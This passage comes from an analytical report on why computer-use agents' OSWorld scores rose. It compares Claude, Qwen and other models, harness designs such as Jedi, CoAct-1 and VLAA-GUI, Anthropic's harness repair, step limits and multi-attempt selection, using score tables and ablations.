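Ablations on smaller open models can show that a training method works and roughly how much it raises their scores. They are weaker evidence about leading models, because gains can change with scale and a lab's other training may already teach some of the same skills.

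## How much comes from stronger underlying models?

Newer models appear to account for most of the rise among agents that work from screenshots alone. The verified score rose by 50 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5 with the same step budget, and about 43 of those points seem to come from the models rather than the software around them. But developers now train general models on software use, so the gain from stronger models includes the effects of some other proposed causes, such as demonstration data and reinforcement learning.

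### Successive Claude models

Yutori lists a verified run for each of six Claude models with 100 steps, no accessibility tree and no coding actions.

| Model | Date of run | Score | Gain on the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jul 2025 | 35.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jul 2025 | 41.4% | +5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 62.9% | +21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mar 2026 | 72.1% | +9.2 |
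| Claude Opus 5 | Aug 2026 | 83.4% | +11.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Aug 2026 | 86.0% | +2.6 |

The setup probably wasn't constant over those 13 months. The maintainers reworded about 10% of the instructions during that time, and the last two models carry the label "[1m]", which probably refers to a context window of one million tokens. (The context window is the amount of material a model can take in at once, and a token is a short piece of text or image.)

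The harness is a bigger concern. By May 2026, Anthropic had set a limit of 128,000 tokens per turn and fixed the tool that lets Claude zoom in on part of the screen. Steel.dev lists self-reported scores for two models from before and after these changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 72.5% to 78.5%, and Claude Mythos Preview rose from 79.6% to 85.4%. The revised harness therefore raised scores by about 6 points with no change of model.

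The August runs may have used a harness similar to Anthropic's revised one, since the verified 86.0% for Fable 5 is close to Anthropic's own 85.0% with that harness. If so, the table overstates the models' recent progress. Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 are 13.9 points apart in the table but only 6.5 in Anthropic's tests with the revised harness. Adding 6.5 to the 36.5 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.6 gives the estimate of 43. The other 7 points in the table come from harness changes and chance.

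The table also switches from Anthropic's mid-priced Sonnet tier to its more expensive Opus and Fable tiers. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, while Sonnet 4.6 costs $3. But the tier seems to matter less than the generation. Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% in Anthropic's tests, almost the same as Sonnet 4.6's score. With the revised harness, Sonnet 5 scored 81.2%, Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% and Fable 5 scored 85.0%, so the three tiers were within 4 points in mid-2026.

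Scores also rose when the limit stayed at 15 steps, so extra steps don't explain the trend either. With that limit on the repaired test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 27.1%, Sonnet 4 scored 31.2%, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9%.

The largest single gain, 21.5 points, came between two models whose version dates are less than five months apart. A jump that size seems more likely to have come from training aimed at computer use than from a general improvement in intelligence.

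### Swapping the model inside one harness

Another way to measure the model's contribution is to keep the harness and replace only the model. Yutori's list allows four such comparisons.

| Harness | Step budget | First model | Replacement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 100 | o3: 53.1% | GPT-5: 63.4% | +10.3 |
| Agent S3, one attempt | 100 | GPT-5: 62.6% | Claude Opus 4.5: 66.0% | +3.4 |
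| UiPath's agent | 50 | GPT-5: 53.6% | Claude Opus 4.5: 64.4% | +10.8 |
| Pointer's agent | 100 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 81.5% | Claude Opus 4.7: 83.6% | +2.1 |

The Agent S3 comparison is the most precise because it averages ten runs with GPT-5 and five with Opus 4.5. The standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points, so the 3.4-point gain is probably real on these tasks. The other scores come from single runs. Gains of 10 points are unlikely to be due to chance, but Pointer's 2.1-point gain easily could be.

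Replacing GPT-5 with Opus 4.5 added three times as many points in UiPath's agent as in Agent S3. The two harnesses score almost the same with Opus 4.5 and 100 steps, at 67.1% and 66.0%, so Agent S3 gained less because it already scored higher with GPT-5. Agent S3 can run code and had twice as many steps, which may have helped GPT-5 get around difficulties with the screen. UiPath could also have improved its harness between the GPT-5 run in September 2025 and the Opus run in December, in which case some of the gain came from the harness rather than the model.

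Swapping one model for another in the same harness can understate the difference between them if the harness makes up for the weaker model's faults. The change in score can also reflect a difference in training rather than general strength. For example, replacing GPT-4o with o3 in the Jedi harness added 21.7 points, but o3 had much more training in step-by-step reasoning.

### What goes into a stronger model

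Alibaba's Qwen series shows how much a general model's training can change from one generation to the next.

| Model | Date | Score | Step budget | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Jul 2025 | 5.0% | 100 | Verified |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | Oct 2025 | 41.6% | 100 | Verified |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, without extended reasoning | Nov 2025 | 31.6% | Not listed | Self-reported |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with extended reasoning | Nov 2025 | 38.1% | Not listed | Self-reported |
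| Qwen3.7 Plus | May 2026 | 73.3% | 100 | Verified |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Aug 2026 | 86.1% | Not listed | Self-reported |

Developers train such models in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it paired with images. In post-training, developers use selected examples and rewards to make it follow instructions and solve problems. Developers used to include interface data mainly in post-training, but the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes using large amounts of it in pretraining.

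Some of that data taught Qwen3-VL to describe and locate the elements of desktop, phone and web interfaces. The rest was multi-step trajectories, which the team generated with an automated system and partly checked by hand. The team also added written reasoning to teach planning and self-correction. A pretraining stage of about one trillion tokens included much more "agent-oriented" data than the previous stage.

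The post-training was less specific to computer use. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, used about 30,000 problems in areas such as mathematics, coding, visual puzzles and locating objects in images. The report doesn't list operating live desktop software among these tasks. Qwen3-VL's gain over Qwen2.5-VL therefore seems to come from recorded or generated examples and better general abilities, rather than from practice on a working computer.

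Training on interface examples could account for most of the 33-point gain from Qwen2.5-VL-72B to the better Qwen3-VL-235B score. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 3.9% with 100 steps, while OpenCUA-32B, which researchers made by training that model on computer-use demonstrations, scored 34.8%. That 31-point gain involved no new pretraining. A rise of this size therefore doesn't require a better general model, though Qwen3-VL may have improved for other reasons.

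Less is public about the next Qwen generations. *LocalLSTC* (2026), a paper on locally run agents, cites Alibaba's February 2026 post on Qwen3.5, which had the subtitle "Towards native multimodal agents". For Qwen3.7 Plus, no dedicated public specification supports Alibaba's benchmark figures, according to WinBuzzer's *Alibaba Pitches Qwen3.7-Plus as Computer-Use AI Agent* (2026). The model's OSWorld score is verified, but outsiders can't tell what training produced it.

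The Decoder reports that in Alibaba's own tests, Qwen3.7 Plus was well ahead of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at operating Android apps and locating screen elements, but had mixed results on general reasoning about images. If the model had only improved in general ability, its lead should have been more even, which suggests that Alibaba concentrated on interface skills.

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (July 2026) gives a much fuller account of how Alibaba's MAI-UI team trained a related specialised model, Qwen-UI-Agent. The team began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate recorded trajectories. It trained separate expert models for phones, desktops and the web, then merged them into one. One stage of reinforcement learning targeted common mistakes in individual actions, such as confusing two similar icons and clicking the wrong one. In another, the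 model practised whole tasks of more than 100 steps, with about 10,000 simulated environments running at once.

Qwen-UI-Agent's team reports a score of 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified. The agent could run text commands as well as click, so this score isn't directly comparable with the verified ones in the table. Its desktop training environment extended OSWorld's virtual machine, which may have given it practice with the benchmark's applications. The team reports that the agent beat its Qwen base model on agent tasks but only performed about as well on general reasoning. Computer-use skill can therefore improve a good deal while general reasoning stays about the same.

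Qwen3.8-Max combines a larger model with broad agent training. It has 2.4 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a context window of up to one million tokens, according to Alibaba (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes a single reward system that ran code, checked text and rendered images against written criteria, and used agents to inspect results. Alibaba also kept the mix of tasks, difficulty levels and harnesses steady across training batches. That could make the model less dependent on any particular harness, but the description doesn't include how much of the mix involved desktop software.

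The 12.8-point gain from Qwen3.7 Plus to Qwen3.8-Max is the least certain in the series. The newer score is self-reported with no step budget, and the two models belong to different product tiers. Outsiders also can't repeat the test with the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max, because it can't process images.

### Resolution, recognition, context and knowledge

Some differences between models can be examined separately, and image resolution is the simplest. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to about 3.75 million pixels, more than three times as many as earlier Claude models, and that this helps with computer use, among other tasks. A full-HD screenshot has about 2.1 million pixels. An earlier model, with a limit below 1.25 million, would have to use a smaller copy, in which a button 20 pixels high would shrink to less than 16.

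Higher resolution should help with small text and icons, but only until the whole screenshot fits at full size. The older limit can't have been a major obstacle by 2026, because Sonnet 4.6, which came out before Opus 4.7, scored 78.5% with the revised harness. Zooming in presumably recovered much of the lost detail.

Visual recognition matters more for models that are bad at it, such as GPT-4o, which improved greatly when paired with Jedi. But completing a task also requires deciding what to do. The two versions of Qwen3-VL-235B scored 68.3% and 66.7% on OSWorld-G, which tests only grounding, such as finding the right button, and 38.1% and 31.6% on OSWorld, which tests whole tasks. The better version's lead was about four times as large on OSWorld, so most of that lead probably came from better decisions about what to do.

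A long context window lets an agent remember more of what it has seen. A full-HD screenshot takes up roughly 2,000 tokens in a model like Qwen3-VL, so that model's 256,000-token window can hold more than 100 screenshots, while a 32,000-token window would hold only about 16. But during supervised fine-tuning, Qwen-UI-Agent received screenshots from at most five consecutive steps, along with a text record of everything earlier. Its score of 79.5% suggests that text can replace most old screenshots on tasks as short as OSWorld's.

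Knowledge of applications is harder to isolate, because an agent that doesn't know where GIMP keeps its export settings might still find them in the menus if it reasons well. The MAI-UI team targets knowledge and reasoning separately when it generates training tasks. "Knowledge coverage" includes an application's functions and conventions, and "capability demand" includes keeping track of progress, following precise constraints and recovering from errors. The *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), on another agent based on Qwen3-VL, also separates knowledge data from trajectory data.

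The distinction affects how well agents should do on new software. Learning LibreOffice's menu locations is little help in an unfamiliar accounting program, but error recovery should carry over. Developers can keep adding knowledge one application at a time, as *OS-Wizard* (2026) does by training Qwen models on explorations of specialised software, though each round of training may help mainly with the software it covers.

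### Does pretraining alone still help?

The most direct evidence comes from software repair and web research rather than screen use. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had finished pretraining but not post-training. Such models continue text but aren't trained to follow instructions, so the researchers gave each one the opening steps of another agent's work and had it continue. If the model repeated itself or tried to submit without changing anything, it got one hint.

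On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Qwen3-30B succeeded in 7.4% of attempts and the later Qwen3.5-35B in 34.2%. Qwen3.5-9B reached 21.9% with less than a third of Qwen3-30B's parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference. The newer generation also did better on tests of terminal use and web research. Qin and colleagues found that the models ranked in the same order after identical light fine-tuning, which suggests that an advantage from pretraining can survive later training.

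Pretraining clearly still helps, but this doesn't mean that more general text and images would be enough. The researchers also tested one of their own models at several stages of pretraining. Its success rate rose from 10.2% to 27.3% in the stage that added trajectory-like data and extended the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Both changes happened together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The next two stages continued training on trajectories and extended the context to 128,000 and then 256,000 tokens, but they added only 3.4 points in total. Longer context alone therefore probably didn't cause the earlier jump, though the first extension may have mattered more than the later ones.

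For screen use, the closest evidence comes from developers who trained models of different sizes for the same purpose. With 100 steps, OpenCUA scored 26.6% with 7 billion parameters, 34.8% with 32 billion and 45.0% with 72 billion. DeepMiner-Mano, from Mininglamp Technology, scored 40.1% with 7 billion and 53.9% with 72 billion. The larger versions started from models with more capacity and probably more pretraining computation, and they were still ahead after interface training. The comparisons aren't perfectly controlled, since the largest OpenCUA model came out months after the others and its training data may have changed.

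Model size seems to matter less when scores are already high. Xiaomi reports 80.8% for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, and 82.0% for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 1.02 trillion. The 1.2-point gap could be chance, and small specialised models such as Holo3 already score about as well. Perhaps a tenth of OSWorld's tasks are still faulty, which leaves little room for a stronger pretrained model to score higher. Any remaining benefit would be easier to detect on harder tasks.

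## How much comes from the software around the model?

The software around the model made a large difference to scores in 2025 but a much smaller one by mid-2026. With 100 steps, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 23.0% alone and 59.9% inside the CoAct-1 framework. Recent Claude and Gemini models gain less than 5 points from an outside framework in most comparisons. Much of the gain from early frameworks came from accurate pointing, which newer models can do themselves.

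Every model needs some harness, so "alone" here means with only a basic loop that passes screenshots to the model and its actions back to the computer.

### One model in five setups

*CoAct-1* compares its own framework with three others that use o3, and Yutori lists the same scores as verified.

| Setup | What it adds to o3 | 15 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | Nothing | 9.1% | 23.0% |
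| Jedi | A separate pointing model | 42.4% | 51.0% |
| GTA1 | A pointing model and a choice among proposed actions | Not listed | 53.1% |
| Agent S2.5 | Several pointing models and repeated planning | 39.0% | 56.0% |
| CoAct-1 | A screen-operating model and a programmer | 39.8% | 59.9% |

The rows are not cumulative, because each team built its own system. Most scores come from single runs, so gaps of two or three points between neighbouring frameworks could be chance. The 28-point gain with Jedi is too large to be chance, and it is about three quarters of the difference between the scores of o3 alone and CoAct-1.

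With 15 steps, the simple Jedi setup outscored both more elaborate frameworks that had a listed score. They overtook it only with more steps.

### Pointing at the right place

In the Jedi setup, o3 receives the screenshot and generates an instruction such as "click the Save button". Jedi, a small vision model, takes the instruction and the same screenshot and returns coordinates.

Results by task type suggest that o3's main problem was giving the right screen coordinates. On office tasks, adding Jedi raised o3's score from 17.2% to 47.9%. On the 24 operating-system tasks, which an agent can often do by typing commands, o3 scored 62.5% alone and 50.0% with Jedi, a difference of three tasks.

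To point to the right place on a screen, a model needs to do more than read labels. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that it also has to know that a floppy disk means "Save", work out which of several close buttons belongs to the top notification bar, and put the cursor between two particular characters.

Jedi's four million training examples came largely from interfaces generated from code. The program that drew each button or slider also recorded its exact position, so nobody had to label it by hand. The dataset also includes design templates, screenshots of real applications and icons extracted from real software. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took about 30 hours on 64 Nvidia H100 chips, a small amount of computing by the standards of leading models.

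Xie and colleagues also tried to teach Jedi to refuse when the target isn't on the screen. They trained it on more than 2.6 million pairs of instructions and unrelated screenshots, but it still rarely refused.

Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025), in *GTA1*, trained their pointing model differently. Earlier models had learned to predict the exact centre of a button, which penalises clicks near the edge even though they work. GTA1's model instead makes several guesses for each screenshot, and a guess earns a reward r of 1 if it lands anywhere inside the target and 0 if it doesn't. Training then compares each guess with the rest of its group:

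A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

If two guesses out of eight hit the target, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each hit gets +1.73 and each miss gets −0.58, so the model shifts towards the guesses that hit. Making the model write out its reasoning before each click lowered its accuracy on a hard pointing test from 50.1% to 46.9%.

That test, ScreenSpot-Pro, shows how much models have improved at pointing to the right place on a screen. It has 1,581 tasks from 23 professional applications, and the average target covers less than 0.1% of the screen, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. On a full-HD screen, 0.1% is a square about 45 pixels wide.

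| Model | Reported in | Targets found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 27.7% |
| OpenAI's Operator | 2025 | 36.6% |
| Jedi-7B | 2025 | 39.5% |
| GTA1-7B | 2025 | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2025 | 53.3% |
| GTA1-32B | 2025 | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 79.5% (87.6% with Python tools) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 82.3% (87.9% with Python tools) |

GPT-4o found 1.3% of the text targets and none of the icons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 72% of targets and Claude Opus 4.8 missed 18%, though the two tests may have used different settings. A general model can now locate targets much more accurately than the specialised models that helped o3 in 2025, so most of this gain has already happened.

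An agent needs to be able to plan, in addition to pointing accurately. Qwen2.5-VL-72B found more targets than Jedi-7B, but on its own it scored only 5.0% on OSWorld-Verified, apparently because it couldn't plan. Jedi scored 51.0% when paired with o3, which could plan but not point.

### Choosing actions, planning and writing code

GTA1 also chooses among several actions at every step. The planning model proposes them, a judge (which can be the same model) picks one, and the pointing model supplies coordinates if the action needs them. The judge picks before the agent does anything on the computer, so the agent doesn't have to undo the rejected actions.

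Choosing among eight proposals raised GTA1's score on the original OSWorld only slightly, from 43.4% to 45.2% with 100 steps and from 41.3% to 43.4% with 50. Most of GTA1's 30-point lead over o3 used alone must therefore come from something else, probably the separate pointing model.

A larger pointing model helped about as much. Savarese and colleagues report that o3 scored 53.1% with their 7-billion-parameter pointing model and 55.4% with the 32-billion one. The larger model also explains part of the 10.3-point rise, mentioned earlier, in GTA1's verified score when GPT-5 replaced o3. With the same pointing model, GPT-5 added about 8 points.

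Agent S2.5 puts more emphasis on planning. Its planner sets subgoals, and the agent makes a new plan after each one. Specialised models locate text, images and structural elements such as table cells. Agent S2.5 scored 2.9 points more than GTA1, but that gap between single runs is too small to show that the extra planning helped.

CoAct-1 keeps its agents' histories separate. When the programmer or the screen operator finishes a subtask, another model summarises what happened for the orchestrator, and CoAct-1 clears the finished agent's memory. This keeps the orchestrator's history short, but it may lose details that matter later.

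The framework's main addition is code. Renaming 50 files by hand might take hundreds of clicks, while a short script does it in one action. *CoAct-1* tests each half of the system separately, with these results:

| Version | Score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| Screen only | 50.7% | 11.2 |
| Both | 60.8% | 10.2 |

Letting the screen-only version write code raised its score by 10 points. More than half of the extra successes were office tasks, where the score rose from 43.5% to 64.8%. The full system completed about one fewer operating-system task than the screen-only version. The 10-point gain therefore reflects programming rather than better use of the screen. A whole script can also count as one step, so an agent that writes code can do more within a 100-step limit.

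CoAct-1 also combines o3 with other models. The smaller o4-mini writes the code, and OpenAI's computer-use-preview operates the screen. Computer-use-preview scored 31.4% alone with 100 steps. The screen-only version of CoAct-1 scored 50.7%, well above what either o3 or computer-use-preview achieved alone and almost the same as o3 with Jedi. Two very different additions brought o3 to about 51%, which again suggests that what it lacked was a way to act on the screen.

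CoAct-1 also needed a strong orchestrator model to score well. With o4-mini as both orchestrator and programmer, it scored 43.4%. Changing only the orchestrator to o3 raised that to 60.8%.

### Claude Opus 4.5 in four harnesses

Four teams tested harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5, all with 100 steps and one attempt per task. These scores are also verified.

| Harness | Score | Can run code |
|---|---|---|
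| Agent S3 | 66.0% (average of 5 runs) | Yes |
| UiPath's agent | 67.1% | No |
| Lenovo's HIPPO | 74.5% | Yes |
| VLAA-GUI | 76.3% | Yes |

Opus 4.5's scores differ by 10 points across harnesses. Coding tools don't explain the gap, because Agent S3 has them and scored lowest. Yutori has no score for Opus 4.5 alone, but it would probably fall between those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (62.9%) and the later Sonnet 4.6 (72.1%). If so, the best harness added between 4 and 13 points, compared with 37 for o3.

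Some of the difference may come from problems with particular programs. The roughly 50 tasks in GIMP and the code editor VS Code account for about 60% of HIPPO's lead over Agent S3. HIPPO scored 95.9% on those tasks and Agent S3 scored 58.4%. A generally better planner should have had a more even lead across programs.

VLAA-GUI targets two common failures: stopping too early and repeating actions that don't work. Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, describe three additions:

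- **A completion check.** The agent turns the instruction into a list of visible conditions, such as "the file is saved". When it believes it has finished, a separate judge reads the original instruction and looks for evidence on the screen. Both must agree before the agent can stop.
- **A loop breaker.** If the same action changes nothing twice, the agent must switch method, for example from clicking to a keyboard shortcut. If the same screen appears three times, it must change strategy. A model also reviews recent steps for less obvious loops.
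- **A search tool.** The agent can ask a model with web search how to do something, and it gets back a short written tutorial.

In one task, the agent had to turn a presentation's slide numbers red. It changed one master slide, the template that controls the design, and tried to stop. The judge rejected this because the number was still grey. A search then showed that a presentation can have several master slides, and the agent found and changed the second one. The judge rejected its next attempt to stop because the file wasn't saved, and accepted the result after the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

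The full VLAA-GUI system scored 71.7% with Sonnet 4.6, a modest improvement over the 69.2% it scored with only the coding and pointing tools. Anthropic's simpler harness had already reached 72.1% with the same model. The two setups differ in other ways, but VLAA-GUI gave Sonnet 4.6 no visible advantage over Anthropic's own tools.

Han and colleagues also removed one part at a time. With 100 steps, the losses were:

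| Part removed | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Completion check | 1.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Loop breaker | 1.8 points | 0.04 points |
| Search tool | 3.0 points | 1.6 points |

The loop breaker did almost nothing for Sonnet 4.6, which gets into loops about half as often as Gemini 3 Flash. The completion check helped Sonnet more, but even with it, 92% of Sonnet's failed tasks ended with the agent wrongly declaring success.

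### Anthropic's harness repair

Faults in a harness can lower a model's score by as much as a new model would raise it. While testing Opus 4.8, Anthropic fixed a zoom tool bug that caused trouble when Claude batched zooming with other actions, and it raised the limit on what Claude could write in one turn from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. These harness changes raised the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview by about 6 points. After retesting earlier models, the company concluded that it had been underreporting their OSWorld scores.

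*Claude Opus 4.8 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports a revised score of 82.8% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, averaged over five runs with 100 steps, so the new model was only 0.6 points better on the same harness.

If the harness repair raised Opus 4.7's score by as much as it raised the other two models' scores, Opus 4.7 scored about 77% before the repair. Almost all of the roughly 6-point gap between that score and Opus 4.8's 83.4% would then be due to the harness rather than the new model.

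Anthropic tested the two changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. The higher output limit may have helped because a model's written reasoning counts towards it, and a model that reaches the limit can't finish reasoning or choose an action. Any gain from the higher limit could equally count as an effect of more reasoning.

### Does the harness matter less as models improve?

If a harness mostly supplies what a model lacks, it should help less as models improve. The available scores mostly fit this pattern. The table uses post-repair scores for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

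| Model | Alone | In a framework | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 23.0% | 59.9% (CoAct-1) | 36.9 | 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | 77.5% (VLAA-GUI) | 4.8 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 78.3% (Laiye's OpenAPA) | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 81.5% (Pointer) | 3.0 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.8% | 83.6% (Pointer) | 0.8 | 0.06 |

The scores for the newer models without a framework are self-reported, and Gemini's has no listed step budget. VLAA-GUI's 77.5% is also self-reported, while the other framework scores are verified. The smaller gains could be due to chance, but the drop in gains from o3 to the newer models is far too large to be. The drop also appears in log-odds, so the newer models having less room to improve doesn't fully explain it.

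The strongest evidence against this pattern was Pointer's apparent gain of 9.4 points with Sonnet 4.6, but that gain shrinks to 3.0 points when the comparison uses Anthropic's repaired harness. Frameworks can also lower scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.5% in VLAA-GUI, 3.7 points below its score without the framework.

Models have absorbed some of the work of these frameworks, and developers have also built some of the same help, such as Claude's zoom tool, into their own harnesses. The result is similar for a user, but a better zoom tool doesn't mean that the model itself has improved.

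How much a harness helps also depends on which programs the agent is using. Han and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on WindowsAgentArena, a set of 154 Windows tasks, with a 50-step limit. Removing the search tool lowered its score by 11.0 points, compared with 0.6 on OSWorld. Removing the completion check lowered the Windows score by 9.1 points but raised the OSWorld score by 2.9. Perhaps the model was already more familiar with OSWorld's applications. If so, a harness could help more with unfamiliar programs than the small gains in the table suggest.

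### Tutorials and predicted screens

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test, in which agents received a tutorial for each of 360 OSWorld tasks. People found 110 of the tutorials online and checked them. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 after searching the web and looking at each task's first screenshot.

In some versions, the agent proposed three actions and a judge chose one. The judge could also see descriptions of the next screens, written by a world model, which is a model that predicts the result of an action. To find out how much a perfect prediction would help, the researchers also carried out each action on the virtual machine, saved the real screenshots for the judge and then reset the machine.

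These are the scores with 50 steps, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and pointing tool | 34.5% | 44.9% | 65.7% |
| With a judge | 32.5% | 47.4% | 65.1% |
| With a tutorial | 45.6% | 51.7% | 68.2% |
| With a tutorial and a judge | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| The same, with three real future screens | 47.5% | 58.0% | 72.3% |

The tutorial alone added 11.1 points to the weakest model, 6.8 to the middle one and 2.5 to the strongest. This would be expected if stronger models already know more of what the tutorials contain. The judge helped little without a tutorial, and with one it helped the middle model most.

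Seeing the real future added at most 1.3 points. The difference wasn't statistically significant for any of the three models, so better predictions probably wouldn't have helped these agents much. Nguyen and colleagues found that the judge often failed to recognise progress or a finished task even when it could see the correct screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false claims of success in VLAA-GUI point to a similar weakness.

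The tutorials were unusually good because each was written or chosen for one specific task. They also gave the Qwen models some of Gemini's knowledge, so part of the gain came from a second model. An agent that had to find its own instructions would probably gain less.

### What is inside the 90.2% agent?

Neither Intelligence Indeed's press release nor the agent's entry on Yutori's list names the underlying model, although the entries for Pointer, HIPPO and VLAA-GUI all name the Claude model those agents use.

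How much the harness contributed depends on which model the agent used, and that model's name is missing. If it was Claude Fable 5, which scored 86.0% alone, the harness added about 4 points, similar to other frameworks in 2026. If it was Sonnet 4.6, the harness added almost 12 points to the model's score after Anthropic's repair, far more than Pointer's harness added.

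## How much comes from more steps and repeated attempts?

Raising the step limit from 15 to 100 accounts for perhaps 10 to 14 of the 78 points. Running each task several times and submitting the best attempt produced the record verified scores of late 2025, but the agents now at the top of the verified list attempt each task only once. Having an agent weigh several possible actions before each step added about 2 points in GTA1.

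### More steps in one attempt

Yutori lists verified scores for these agents at three step limits:

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Change from 15 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% | +13.9 |
| o3 with Jedi | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4o with Jedi | 26.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% | +2.5 |
| CoAct-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% | +20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% | +10.2 |
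| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% | +6.0 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 24.3% | 28.2% | 26.6% | +2.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% | +2.9 |

With more steps, o3 more than doubled its score, while OpenCUA-7B stayed between 24% and 28%. Most agents gained little or nothing after the fiftieth step.

The two Jedi rows are the cleanest comparison, because GPT-4o and o3 use the same pointing model. With extra steps, o3 gained 8.6 points and GPT-4o gained 2.5, so the benefit depends heavily on the model that does the planning. It also depends on pointing, since between 50 and 100 steps o3 gained 5.8 points alone but only 0.4 with Jedi. Without Jedi, o3 probably used many of its steps to repeat missed clicks.

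A higher step limit helps only if the agent would otherwise run out of steps and can still recover. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested four small models on OSWorld with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. With higher limits, fewer attempts ran out of steps, but more ended with the agent wrongly declaring success. Scores therefore changed little, while compute use kept rising.

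The models also needed some memory of what they had already tried. Without earlier screenshots they averaged about 18%, often because they kept clicking the same menu items. One earlier screenshot raised the average above 25%. The average peaked at 28.6% with four and fell to 27.2% with eight, as the models more often claimed success falsely.

For strong agents, 100 steps is usually more than enough on OSWorld. Leading agents average about 30 steps per task, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), so a limit of 15 would cut off many attempts, while a limit of 100 would cut off few. On *MyPCBench* (2026), another benchmark, GPT-5.5 completed 54 of 184 tasks perfectly, and only four of those took more than 100 steps.

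The averaging method from the Claude example gives a rough estimate of how much extra steps contributed to the whole rise. Weak models gained little from a higher step limit. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained 0.6 points, and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained about 7, though it also got a better prompt. Nobody has published a 15-step score for Claude Fable 5. If it would lose 20 points at that limit, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does, the extra steps account for about 10 to 14 points of the rise. If it would lose 40, they account for about 20 to 24.

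Allowing more steps gives a mostly one-time gain on OSWorld, because strong agents rarely need more than 100 steps there. Longer tasks need higher limits, but extra steps alone are often not enough. With 500 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*. The agents tested there used less than 7% of their budgets to find and fix their own errors.

Step limits are also hard to compare across harnesses. One step in Agent S3 can start a coding session of up to 20 steps, and the best Opus 4.8 setup on OSWorld 2.0 sends actions in batches. In November 2025, an agent from GBOX.AI scored a verified 64.2% with a limit of 15 steps, over 20 points more than Sonnet 4.5 with the same limit.

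### Several candidate actions at each step

Choosing among eight proposed actions at each step added only about 2 points to GTA1's score with o3, but the method may help weaker models more. In tests by GTA1's developers, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored higher with 32 proposals per step and a limit of 15 steps than with one proposal per step and a limit of 100.

That gain is smaller than it sounds, because UI-TARS-1.5-7B gets so little from extra steps that an improvement of about 3 points would be enough. The method also needs up to 480 proposals, plus the judge's work, to replace at most 100. Its main advantage is speed, because the model can generate the proposals in parallel.

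Lee and Choi found that four proposals worked better than one when a small model did the planning. This was partly because the planner sometimes wrote actions in a format that the software couldn't read, and extra proposals made it more likely that at least one was usable. These agents still scored below a simpler setup in which one model did everything, and they used far more tokens.

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) describes an approach for web-browsing agents that uses less computation. The agent samples several candidate actions and treats them as votes. It uses extra computation only when the votes disagree, because a judge choosing among the candidates adds little when they are all the same.

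An agent that chooses one action at a time can't easily recover from a bad plan. For example, if it has started editing a spreadsheet by hand, the next clicks it proposes may all be reasonable, even though a short script would have been easier. Starting the task again gives it a chance to write the script instead.

### Ten attempts and a judge

The best-documented system for choosing among whole attempts is Behavior Judge, which produced Agent S3's record scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, explain how it works:

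1. The agent attempts the task ten times, each time on a fresh copy of the same virtual machine.
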